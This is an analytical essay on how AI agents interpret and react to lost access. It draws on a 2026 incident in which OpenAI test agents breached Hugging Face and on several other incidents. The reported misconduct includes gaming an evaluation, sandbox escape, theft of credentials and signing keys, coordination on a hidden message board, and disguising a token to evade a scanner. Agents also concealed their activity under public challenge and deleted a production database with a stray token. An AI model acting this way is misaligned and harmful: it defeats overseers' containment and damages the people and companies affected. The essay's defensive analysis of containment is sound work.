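The calculation shows what a well-informed observer could conclude, but a real agent may lack that observer's information. A new run, for instance, may have no history of token failures. The defender can make a better estimate by counting in its logs how often tokens failed when nobody had flagged anything.

A language model may misapply Bayes' rule even with the right numbers. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models tended to be more consistent with the rule. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reported that models approximated it but departed from it in predictable ways, even when the prompt told them to follow it.

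*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested the arithmetic more directly. In one task, a model had to use experimental results to identify which of eight classes a fictional protein belonged to. The researchers gave it the prior probabilities and the exact distributions behind the results. Without a reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering, the five models tested drifted far from the correct answers after a few experiments. The three models that had such a mode came close to the exact answers when they used it. In a harder version, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed to run code to get good results.

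The task supplied the numbers that a contained agent would lack. Filbry and colleagues' other task, the game of Twenty Questions, is closer to the agent's situation because the model had to supply its own probabilities. Reasoning improved the results there too, but the researchers could check only whether a model's conclusions were consistent with its own estimates. A consistent agent could still start from a bad estimate. If it believed that tokens failed in 0.1% of hours when the true rate was 2%, it would put the chance of a flag at 89% instead of 29%.

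The agent may also consider too few explanations. Turing warned codebreakers always to bear in mind "other theories not yet suggested". An agent that considers only a flag or an outage misses the possibility that the team was responding to another agent with the same key. It may also be right that a monitor flagged it but wrong about which action triggered the flag.

Some agents may never consider detection. An agent that treats a rejected token as a technical fault in effect gives detection a prior probability of zero, which no likelihood ratio can raise. Measuring how common this is requires records of what agents wrote and did.

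The opposite error is to suspect a flag that does not exist. *Belief in Information Flow* (Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, 2005) distinguishes a belief's certainty from its accuracy. In its example, an attacker who is quite sure of the wrong password tries it and learns something, even though the attacker becomes less certain. Similarly, an agent convinced that it was flagged might learn of a company-wide outage and become less certain but more accurate. Until then, it could react as if it had been detected, perhaps by hiding its work or abandoning the task, even though no monitor had flagged anything. A defender who looks only at what real containment reveals would overlook this case, because an ordinary outage caused it.

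## What agents did when their access was cut in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 5 and 20 July, each company cut off some of the agents' access to its own systems. Outside investigators later read what the agents had written while they worked, including what a few wrote when their access failed.

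OpenAI describes the attack and its own response in its technical report on the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how the agents behaved and reasoned. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from what they published.

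The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. They worked in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access, but they could install software from an internal package server. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and some were impossible by the permitted method. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass, and some found they could leave one another messages on the package server. About 1,200 agents joined this message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

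Hugging Face believes the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat the evaluation, according to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues think most agents were more interested in learning how the automated scorer worked than in stealing answers. On either account, the agents wanted access for the sake of a test score. That may have affected how they interpreted losing access, because an agent seeking a score mainly needs to know whether a route still works, while a spy also needs to know whether anyone has noticed.

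### The run that continued after 27 June

OpenAI could have contained the agents earlier. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the package server. The next day a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, a systematic search for open network services. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server as both a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

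OpenAI gives no reason for this advice, and nothing in its account suggests that the staff held back to avoid tipping off the agents. For the agents, however, the result was the same as if OpenAI had been watching them in secret, because nothing changed. Until 4 July they ran commands on the server and shared credentials through the message board. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. (An internal team had already noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May.)

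### The package server, 5 to 8 July

The first containment followed an outage late on 4 July, when the agents sent so many requests that the package server became unavailable. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that somebody had taken over the server with administrator rights. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

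A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July. OpenAI stopped giving new tasks the credential that agents had shared, and it blocked the requests they had used to gain administrator rights. Rebuilding the server also removed any footholds that the responders might have missed. OpenAI mentions one unauthorised account in its description of the 5 July investigation, but its table of events lists two that agents had created on 26 June, and a fresh server would contain neither.

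Evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuild, agents reached the public internet through the new server, using a weakness OpenAI had not known about. By that afternoon they were leaving one another messages again, by a different method.

This does not show that any agent noticed the revocation, although it looks like the work of a determined intruder who lost one foothold and found another, as in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's warning about resetting credentials too early. The first agents in the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined started at about 21:00 on 7 July. These were new runs, so their context windows would not have contained the errors that earlier runs received. They started without the old shared credential, so they could not have seen it fail. The rebuild had also erased the old messages, which removed the most obvious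 way for an earlier agent to warn them.

The new agents had the same kind of impossible task and a similar package server, which may be enough to explain their similar behavior. The research model had also trained while the earlier message board existed, so it could have carried over a habit without any record of the revocation.

Agents still running on 5 July would have had little to notice either. The server had already failed under load, and an agent's requests would fail whether the server was overloaded or an administrator had switched it off. Because the outage already explained the failed requests, further failures were almost no evidence that an agent had been flagged.

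At 12:56 on 6 July, after the rebuild but before evaluations resumed, the new server rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses and returned error 400, the general code for a bad request. OpenAI doesn't identify what made these attempts. If they came from agents that had used the old server, those agents found a route closed that had been open two days earlier, and could have drawn a conclusion from it. There is no published record of what they wrote.

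Because OpenAI's leaders did not yet understand how important the message board was, the responders had repaired the server without addressing the communication between agents. The rebuild wiped the messages only as a side effect.

### The mass stop on 12 July

By 11 July, hundreds of agents were attacking Hugging Face. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the message board stopped running at the same moment. They came from two batches that had started at different times. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators used for much of their analysis, identified eleven agents as the most important coordinators of the attack. All eleven had stopped by early that morning.

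Wijk and colleagues could not establish what caused the stop. They think an external process probably killed the agents, because so many stopped together and they found no sign that the agents expected to run out of budget then. But they did not examine the ends of those transcripts to confirm this. Deliberate containment seems unlikely, since OpenAI says it detected the suspicious activity on 19 July, and its table of key events has no entry for the stop.

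The mass stop matters for judging the containment that followed, because the agents' activity had roughly halved before the day Hugging Face locked them out. Hugging Face's own technical timeline, published on 27 July, covers about 17,600 actions that the company recovered from the agents' logs on a code sandbox, according to an excerpt in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily totals of 7,677 actions on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. A defender who compared only the peak with the end might credit the lockout with a decline that began earlier. Wijk and colleagues attribute the decline to the mass stop and to the lack of anything useful about the scorer.

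The stop also removed many of the agents whose reactions would have been most informative. An agent that had coordinated the attack for a day might have interpreted a failed credential differently from an agent with a minor role, but the leading coordinators were gone by 13 July.

### Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents

On 13 July, Hugging Face cut the remaining agents off from its infrastructure. It also asked Modal, a cloud computing provider, to lock the agents out of a customer's sandbox that they had taken over and were using as a base. OpenAI had not yet connected its tests with the intrusion. After Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July, early coverage such as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described an autonomous agent system without naming its operator.

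Hugging Face could close its own systems to the agents, but it could not end their runs on OpenAI's computers. The agents therefore kept working and could notice that they had lost access. Wijk and colleagues paraphrase what three of the agents wrote in their chains of thought, the working notes a model produces before it acts.

| What the agent found | How it explained the loss | What it decided to do |
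|---|---|---|
| A private token for a software repository host did not work | The token had expired a while ago | Considered making a new one, lacked the access to do so, and waited |
| It had no permissions, and a service returned error 503 | Maintenance or another cause at first, then too much activity | Post to the message board and wait for the service to recover |
| A credential was invalid | No cause given | Tell the message board |

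None of the three agents named detection as the cause or mentioned that somebody at Hugging Face might have revoked its access. The first agent's explanation may have been correct. Wijk and colleagues present the excerpts as examples of agents that noticed revoked Hugging Face keys or the loss of other infrastructure, but don't establish whether that agent's token had expired or somebody had revoked it.

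The second agent's guesses match the usual meaning of the error. Web servers return code 503 when a service is temporarily unavailable, typically because of overload or maintenance. Overload was also plausible because hundreds of agents had been attacking Hugging Face two days earlier.

Still, a well-informed observer would have given detection much more weight. These agents had taken part in a break-in, or were at least using what others had obtained from it, so the prior probability of a flag was high. If it was 50%, and ordinary failures were so common that the likelihood ratio was only 8, the lowest in the earlier invoicing example, the failure would raise the probability to 89%. The agents may have had enough information to suspect a response and still not have considered one.

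Their decisions also show that an agent can remain a risk even when it attributes its lost access to something other than being flagged. The first agent looked for a way to replace the token and seems to have stopped because it lacked access to another system. The second intended to wait until the service recovered, so it might well have resumed if Hugging Face had restored access too soon.

### The notice to the other agents

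The third agent did post its message, reporting that a Hugging Face token was "now conclusively" invalid. It gave the error code 401 (authentication failed) and added "laneDead". The agents used "lane" for one agent's or team's share of the attack, so the agent was saying that this route was closed and not worth trying again.

Agents that had never used the token could read the notice and compare it with their own failures, although it didn't identify who had closed the route or include advice to hide. Messages also stayed on the board after the runs that posted them had ended. Wijk and colleagues found that a later set of agents rediscovered the board after 13 July, so agents that were not running when Hugging Face acted may also have read the notice.

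Some evidence could point to more alarm among the agents. According to noze, the actions that Hugging Face recovered from 13 July included copying data out, securing continued access and cleaning up. The last two would fit an intruder who had been warned, but intruders also do them when they believe nobody has noticed, and the daily summary does not show whether the agents did them before or after losing access. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* puts the last recovered action at 14:14 UTC. That time does not show when the agents were locked out, because a log of actions can include failed attempts.

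### How much the three reactions can support

The three excerpts are examples and don't show that all, or even most, of the agents blamed technical faults. Nobody has published a count of how agents reacted. Wijk and colleagues ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts for behaviour such as attacks on Hugging Face, deception of humans and tampering with records, but none of the searches was specifically for reactions to lost access.

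The wording is also uncertain because these three excerpts are paraphrases. OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish only thirty excerpts of raw reasoning. The investigators put angle brackets around passages whose meaning they were unsure of, including the second agent's remarks about maintenance and excess activity and the first agent's remark that it lacked access to the system it needed. It is therefore clearer that the agents didn't mention detection than what explanations they gave instead.

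The underlying set of about 1,300 transcripts was fairly complete for agents that used the message board. Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of 100 messages and estimated that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity. But OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for the name of the board's location, so an agent that lost access without using the board would probably be missing. Many transcripts also lacked a small amount of activity, and some seemed to end early, so an agent might have reached a different conclusion in a part that the investigators never saw.

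Most transcripts were extremely long, many of them millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarize them. These analyst agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. They might, for example, accept "the service is overloaded" without asking whether that conclusion was reasonable. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the incident, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them.

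The investigation covered events only through 13 July, the day of the lockout. An agent that waited for a service to recover might have reached a different conclusion on 14 July, after a day of errors. The published reactions are first impressions, and a defender would also want to know what agents concluded after several failed retries.

### When agents did recognise a defence

Wijk and colleagues also searched the transcripts more broadly for reasoning about how to avoid detection by humans. They found it only rarely and in weak forms, which gives some support to the impression from the three excerpts. In the clearest examples, agents used dishonest labels. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as temporary network diagnostics. Agents also put great effort into altering the records of their own work, but in the cases the investigators saw, they did so to fool the automated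 scorer.

By contrast, the agents frequently reasoned about automated security checks. One agent found that every relay it had tried was blocked, and concluded that Hugging Face's detection of such relays was very broad. Another had a change rejected and correctly attributed this to a scanner that looks for exposed credentials. Both agents inferred a defence from a refusal, but in each case the defence was a fixed rule that blocked the agent's next step, not a response to the agent being flagged.

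One agent came closer to anticipating containment. It considered keeping a method off the message board for a while, in case a swarm of other agents used it and the service's operators fixed the weakness. Wijk and colleagues think the agent's phrase "service patch" may have referred to a wider range of human responses. The agent was at least aware that it could lose access because of conspicuous activity, although nothing had been cut off yet.

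The agents' containers also reset from time to time without explanation, and an agent could lose recent work and its memory of that work. Agents on the board first suspected that the containers were running out of memory, but dropped that idea when others reported resets without heavy memory use. Some then proposed that the resets followed a regular schedule, but their predictions failed. Eventually one agent built an automatic log of reset times. The explanations that Wijk and colleagues describe were all technical, but the agents tested them against one another's experience and could have done the same with explanations for a revoked credential.

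Agents could also draw conclusions from another agent's silence. When one agent volunteered for a risky attempt to trigger a reset and never reported back, the others grew concerned over the next ten minutes and eventually warned everyone not to repeat the attempt. The timing made the likely cause easy to identify, which was not the case when a Hugging Face token failed two days after the main break-in.

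The agents therefore seem to have been capable of the reasoning needed to recognize containment. On the limited evidence, they reasoned this way about scorers, filters and faulty machines much more often than about people who might be investigating them. Their task may have encouraged this, because the scorer decided whether they passed and no human took part in the test.

### Leftover keys on 19 July

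Hugging Face's lockout did not affect OpenAI's package server. On the morning of 13 July, agents had taken over that server a second time and stolen its signing key, the secret it uses to approve administrator tokens. They had been trying to get more out of the server since 8 July and had prepared this attack by 03:06 on 13 July. An intruder warned by losing access elsewhere might also do this, but without the exact time of the lockout, there is no good reason to treat it as the cause.

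On 19 July, agents in a separate run found what earlier agents had left in a part of the server's storage that anyone could read: the signing key, the material needed to decrypt it, and code for making tokens. They used these to create a new administrator token, which the server accepted. They were not recovering administrator access that they had lost. OpenAI says that these agents used a different internal model from the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

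The signing key mattered more for containment than any single token. If OpenAI had revoked an administrator token but left the key valid, an agent could have used the key to make a new token within moments.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 that day. At 16:48, during the investigation, an agent created another administrator account. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37 and deleted the new account at 00:55 on 20 July. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. They also closed the weaknesses that had let agents run commands on the server and gain control of the surrounding cluster of machines.

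Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues report how any agent reacted to these removals. This may be because few agents were left to notice, since OpenAI began stopping runs more than seven hours before it deleted the account from the previous afternoon. On 13 July, however, Hugging Face had to cut access while the runs continued.

Some agents on related models kept running in other workloads until 23 July, and OpenAI found and shut down one more version on 29 July. These agents may have noticed that the package server and outside connections no longer worked. But OpenAI had applied those restrictions across its research environment, so losing access was weak evidence that a monitor had flagged any particular agent.

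### What the rotated credentials showed OpenAI

Another defender learned something from Hugging Face's containment. On 17 July, after learning of the breach, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 20 July it got in touch again because its responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and it wanted Hugging Face to replace them.

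Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of those credentials during its own response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes this as the moment OpenAI realised both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI says only that the match made a connection possible. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account, which made the connection much stronger.

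Unlike an agent that received only an "invalid" error, OpenAI could ask why Hugging Face had replaced these two credentials. It had something to ask about because its responders had preserved the agents' files before removing them from public view.

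## How agents react to lost access in tests and other incidents

Of the three agents that noticed they had lost access to Hugging Face, two blamed technical causes and the third gave no cause. Other tests and incidents from 2026 also show how agents react when something they need stops working or turns out to be unavailable. An agent can stop and report the problem, wait, try again, look for a substitute or conceal what it has done, and it may do several of these in turn.

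In most published cases, either the agent never had access or a fixed rule blocked its next step, so no defender took access away. These cases are still useful because an agent with a rejected token and an agent with no token face much the same choice between telling somebody and finding another way to finish the task. But they can't show how an agent reacts when it loses access shortly after doing something suspicious.

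### An AI attacker against an AI defender

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack practice networks while other AI agents defended them. In every defended run, the attacker used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The defender used either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that a company can run on its own machines. The defender could block network addresses, stop processes, rotate credentials, isolate machines and set up decoys.

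The first set of tests used hour-long sessions on two networks, one of 6 machines and one of 30, with a target file on each machine. Without a defender, the attacker captured all 6 files on the smaller network and 20 of 30 on the larger. When a defender protected only one machine, the attacker captured 4 files on the smaller network and between 18 and 21 on the larger. When the defence covered every machine, the attacker captured none. The researchers report results for 16 combinations of network, defensive strategy and defender model, apparently one for each.

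The zero scores are weak evidence about containment, because the defenders had closed the ways in before the attacker gained a lasting foothold, so it had almost no access to lose.

Two longer and more complex exercises are more relevant. One simulated a company network of about 20 machines, and the other simulated two linked organisations with about 15 machines between them. The defender started 30 minutes before the attacker and had administrator passwords and a full description of the network. Each of the two defender models played one session of each exercise, making four defended sessions in total. The table shows how many machines the attacker took over.

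| Exercise | No defender | Opus 4.6 as defender | alias2-mini as defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company network | 11 in 4 h 11 min (better of two sessions) | 6 in 12 h 9 min | 11 in 4 h 45 min |
| Two linked organisations | 16 in about 48 hours, over several sessions | None in 6 h 53 min | None in 4 h 39 min |

On the company network, the Opus 4.6 defender reset all the passwords in the main user directory. This slowed the attacker down, but the defender had left the monitoring system on its default password. The attacker logged in there, found one of the new passwords in a record of the defender's commands, and used it to take control of the directory. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues don't make clear whether the reset disabled a password the attacker already had or happened before the attacker had found any.

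In the other exercise, the Opus 4.6 defender noticed the attacker's scans after 32 minutes and blocked its address on the firewalls and mail servers within another 16. The attacker spent the remaining six hours trying to get around the block with methods such as disguising its address and connecting through another machine. The researchers ended the session after a long period of inactivity. The attacker also failed against alias2-mini, but mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated logins.

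Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues quote no reasoning in which the attacker considers whether somebody has detected it. It seems to have worked out that its address was blocked, since a new address would not help in an outage. However, firewalls often block addresses automatically, so the attacker could have concluded this without suspecting an investigation.

The attacker's instructions make its behaviour harder to interpret. The researchers had told it to stop all activity if it suspected detection, and to stay dormant for two or three days if its confidence was high. But they had also told it to try its other ways in after losing access, and to start again if none worked. It kept trying for six hours, so either it had not concluded that it was detected or it did not follow the instruction to stop. It is plausible that it did not follow the instruction, because it was also noisy despite being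 told to be stealthy. A human operator sometimes sent the word "continue" when an agent paused, which the attacker might have taken as permission to carry on.

The account of the four sessions mentions password resets and blocked addresses, but no decoys and no machines isolated in response to the attack. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the attacker would have reacted to decoys or isolation.

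### Stopping, waiting and trying again

The best evidence that agents sometimes stop comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company reports that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached a sandbox's limits. A newer internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, often kept trying. In one test, the user had asked it to post its results only to the messaging service Slack, but the project's instructions called for publishing them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and published the results on GitHub.

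Earlier models gave up on that part of the task. OpenAI describes them as less persistent and says they failed to find a weakness, so they may have stopped because they ran out of ideas. If so, a defender can't assume that a more capable agent would stop at the same point.

There is less evidence that agents wait for their access to return. One of the agents locked out of Hugging Face planned to wait for a service to recover, and another waited because it could not replace its token. The inactive attacker in the cyber exercise may not have been waiting for access, since agents in those tests sometimes paused because they expected instructions. No agent in the other incidents clearly chose to wait.

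Agents probably often retry a credential after a service has rejected it, but none of these sources reports how often. The attackers in the cyber exercises made thousands of login attempts, but most were guesses at passwords they had never had. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that agents repeated work in sessions longer than eight hours because the software around the model summarised older parts of the conversation to save space, and the summaries left out credentials and earlier findings. A contained agent could likewise retry a revoked token because a summary omitted the earlier failure, and a defender might mistake this for determination.

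An agent may also try to repair what looks like a fault. OpenAI reports that when every command on a machine hung, its long-running model tried to kill every process it had permission to kill. That command timed out before it had any effect. An agent on a partly isolated machine might see similar symptoms, and a repair like this, if it worked, could destroy evidence investigators need.

### Looking for a substitute

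Agents that look for a substitute appear in nearly all of these sources. One of OpenAI's examples comes close to a real loss of access. In one of the long-running model's earlier sessions, which OpenAI replayed to test new safeguards, the model found that a resource that had been running was gone. It then explored and logged in to the same user's other machines, and tried unsuccessfully to get into other employees' machines. OpenAI saw no good reason for this but rated it as low severity. OpenAI doesn't explain why the resource had disappeared or how the model interpreted its absence.

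The agents in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) were looking for a hidden piece of information in simulated networks. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a mistake had left them connected. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching its fictional target, found a real company with the same name online and broke into that company's systems. In another run, an internal research model could not reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application.

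The research model later concluded that this company was real and stopped for that reason, while it still had access. Opus 4.7 also recognised that its target was real, but continued in all four runs.

Anthropic found these cases, and a sixth run with a different model, among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic was searching for runs in which a model had reached the internet, so it would not have counted an agent that lost one route and found another inside its sandbox. The small number of cases therefore doesn't show that agents rarely look for substitutes.

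The sixth run shows how an agent that believes it is in a simulation can misread other people's defences. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, and when automated security scanners began to install it, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise. It might also have taken a suspended account for part of the exercise. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic does not describe any reaction from the model.

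While researchers were developing the tests in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, blocked attacker agents looked for other ways to get access. They began to attack the platform that hosted the exercise and the defender's own machine, which they were not supposed to touch. The researchers then had to declare both off limits in the instructions. In one run, the attacker and defender shared a computer, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords. It used the passwords to bypass the defences entirely.

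### Concealment

*Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a clear example of concealment. In July 2026 AISI, which tests advanced models for the government, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models that had open internet access. In 10 of those runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub.

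When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Unlike an unexplained "invalid" error, the public challenge left little doubt that a person was suspicious. But the agent had not lost any access at that point, and it had already been deceiving people with false identities before the challenge.

AISI ended all runs and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of its first alert. GitHub also suspended the account the agent had created, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The agent probably never noticed the suspension, because AISI appears to have contacted GitHub only after ending the runs. None of these incidents shows how an agent responds to a suspended account, even though suspension is one of the most recognisable forms of containment.

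OpenAI describes a different sort of concealment. An automated scanner blocked a request from OpenAI's long-running model because it contained an authentication token. The model then disguised the token so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it. It explained this in its comments to the user, so a user who read them could have stopped it.

None of these cases shows an agent hiding its work because it had lost a credential. That isn't strong evidence that agents don't do so, since few of the investigators could observe an agent whose credential had been revoked.

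### When the flag was wrong

If a monitor flagged the invoicing agent by mistake, the agent may look for another token to finish the script. The containment would then have led it to use a credential that nobody gave it, which is more serious than opening a misfiled document and is the kind of conduct containment is meant to prevent.

An agent doing legitimate work behaved this way at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. In late April 2026, the company was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Claude Opus 4.6. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the agent encountered a credential mismatch during routine work in a staging environment, where developers test changes before release. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion required a token, which the agent found in a completely different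 part of the company's data.

According to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the request erased the company's live database and the backups stored with it, disrupting the company and its customers for 30 hours. The agent had not asked a human first. Most of what is known about the incident comes from PocketOS's chief executive, Jer Crane. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a security team caused the credential mismatch. But an agent that reacts this way to an ordinary credential problem might well react the same way to a revocation, because the two can look identical.

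Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in the model before its release. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* notes that Anthropic's documentation called the model "overly agentic" at times, meaning that it took risky actions without asking permission. Papirus, in *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter*, a video about that documentation, describes a case where Anthropic asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, but the model was not logged in. It searched the system, found another person's access token and used it. The invoicing agent would face the same choice, although this account is second-hand and the model was missing a login rather than losing one.

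Opus 4.6 was also the attacker in all the defended cyber exercises, so much of the evidence about substitutes comes from one model. Newer models may behave better or worse. The research model that stopped on its own was the most recent of the three in Anthropic's disclosure, but Anthropic warns against concluding much from so few cases.

If innocent agents often look for another credential after losing one, a defender learns less from seeing an agent do it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of flagged agents are doing something harmful, and that after losing a token, 90% of the harmful agents and 30% of the innocent ones try another credential. Seeing an agent try one then raises the probability that it is harmful from 20% to only 43%. If only 1% of innocent agents did this, the probability would rise to 96%. A security team used to human employees, who rarely borrow a colleague's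 login when their own stops working, might assume a rate closer to 1%. It would then treat an innocent agent's reaction as confirmation that the flag was correct, and cut off more access.

Defenders still need to respond when an agent uses a second credential, whatever its reasons. The agent at PocketOS was trying to fix a problem when it caused the data loss, and the damage was the same as if it had meant harm. Defenders can make an agent less likely to find another credential by removing stray tokens from files before any incident, which helps whether or not the flag was right.

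Another option is to pause the agent instead of removing one of its credentials. OpenAI built a monitor for its long-running model that reviews each session as a whole, pauses it if something looks wrong and alerts the user. If the alarm was false, the user can let the work continue. A paused agent can't look for a substitute credential, and the user may know at once why the salary file was in the invoicing folder. OpenAI made the first version cautious and has since been tuning it to reduce unnecessary interruptions, but it gives no figure for false alarms. The method also relies on the user's judgment, which might not work if the user asked for the suspicious action.

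A plain message might help too. An agent that reads "Your access is suspended while we check something. Stop work and contact the security team" has less reason to treat the failure as a fault to work around. But it may ignore the message, as OpenAI's model ignored the instruction to post only to Slack. The message also tells an agent with harmful aims that it has been flagged, which the defender may want to keep secret. The AISI agent's response to a public challenge shows how an agent can react.

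Sometimes an agent cuts off its own access without having been flagged. In one of the cyber exercises, the alias2-mini defender turned off password logins on its own machine without first setting up a key, and locked itself out for the rest of the session. Because such a loss comes right after something the agent did, an agent that relied on timing alone could easily mistake it for a response to its conduct.

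### An announced shutdown and an unexplained loss

Researchers also study how models behave when they learn of a plan to shut them down or replace them. In a typical experiment, the model reads about the plan in its instructions or in a message, and the researchers record whether it interferes with the plan. If the model behaves worse than in an otherwise identical run without the plan, knowing about upcoming containment can change its behaviour.

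Such an experiment skips the step that matters most in the invoicing case. A model that has read about its own shutdown doesn't need to infer anything, while the invoicing agent has only a rejected token with several possible explanations. Even a very high rate of resistance to an announced shutdown would therefore not show how often agents react badly to a revoked token. For that, a defender also needs to know how often they suspect a flag. If 20% of contained agents concluded that they had been flagged, and 30% of those then concealed their work, only 6% would conceal it because of the tip-off. (These figures are invented as well.)

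A model told it will be replaced has time to act before it loses anything, whereas an agent usually discovers a revocation when its token has already failed, and may then have fewer means of resisting. The agent also has less at stake, since it has lost one credential and may still be able to finish its task, while a model facing replacement can't finish its task unless it prevents the replacement. But a conspicuous announcement may make a model suspect a test and behave differently.

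An agent can search for substitute credentials without knowing about containment. The agent at PocketOS went looking for a token after what seems to have been an ordinary mismatch. An agent that doesn't suspect it was flagged can do the same after its credential is revoked, so hiding the reason for the revocation solves only part of the defender's problem.

A more direct experiment would give many copies of an agent the same task and revoke the same token in every run. Some copies would receive only an error code, others a message that the token had expired, and others a notice that a security team had suspended their access. If the copies that received the notice concealed more of their work than the others, the difference would measure the effect of telling an agent it was flagged. If researchers could read the agents' reasoning, they could also use the runs with only an error code to measure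 how often an agent suspects it was flagged without being told.

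## How the signal reaches other agents, later runs and training

A containment action aimed at one agent can inform others. If the company revokes the invoicing agent's token, any other agents that share it also lose access, and a later run of the invoicing agent may read a note about the failure. If the developer trains a model on such runs, the model may change even if no agent worked out what had happened. If the company publishes an account of the incident, later models may learn from it.

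### One key, many holders

Before July 2026, OpenAI gave many of its training and evaluation workloads the same credential for its package server. The server was already down when OpenAI revoked the credential on 5 July. If the server had been working, every workload using the credential would have received an error at its next request, including agents with unrelated tasks.

When a shared credential fails, every agent that uses it can receive the signal, but it is hard to tell whose action caused the failure. Suppose ten agents share the invoicing agent's token, each has an independent 1% chance of being flagged in a given hour, and the other figures from the earlier example still apply. If the token fails, the chance that a monitor flagged any particular agent is about 9%, compared with 29% when only one agent uses the token. But the chance that a monitor flagged at least one of the ten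 is about 81%, because any of them could give the team a reason to revoke the token.

The agents may be able to undo this blurring by telling each other what they did. If one mentions that it opened a salary file just before the failure, the others can guess the cause.

When ten agents share a credential, revoking it to contain one of them cuts off all ten. If the other nine are innocent, this helps the defender because the contained agent can't be sure its own conduct prompted the revocation, although nine agents lose access for nothing. If all ten are copies of a model with the same tendency to misbehave, the revocation warns the other nine before the team has investigated them. Separate credentials avoid both problems but give the contained agent a clearer signal.

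A defender may not know how many agents hold a credential. On 10 July, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and posted them on the message board, where any agent could copy them. When Hugging Face cut off access three days later, it probably had no way of knowing how many agents would notice.

Agents can also learn about one another through a service they share. According to Wijk and colleagues, the package server did not keep its users' activity separate, so agents could see others installing software before anyone had sent a message. If a team stopped one of those agents, the others might notice that its requests had ended.

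### Notes that outlast a run

Many agents keep notes in a file because a new run has no memory of the previous one. Suppose the invoicing agent writes, "Token stopped working after I opened the salary file." The next morning, a new run gets a new, working token, but it also reads the earlier run's evidence and guess about the cause.

A later agent can take over an earlier agent's findings, as happened on the July message board. About ten hours after the main board started, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. It asked for the founder's notes, received a file of findings, and decided not to inspect some source code because the founder had already done so. Agents could pass on a list of closed routes in the same way. The notice posted on 13 July about a Hugging Face token that no longer worked was a small step towards such a list.

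Practices spread through the board as well. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, agents began to sign messages cryptographically to prove who had written them. Wijk and colleagues found that by the end of the day at least 19 agents had posted keys and there were 429 signed messages. Later agents that rediscovered the board took up the practice and sent many more signed messages.

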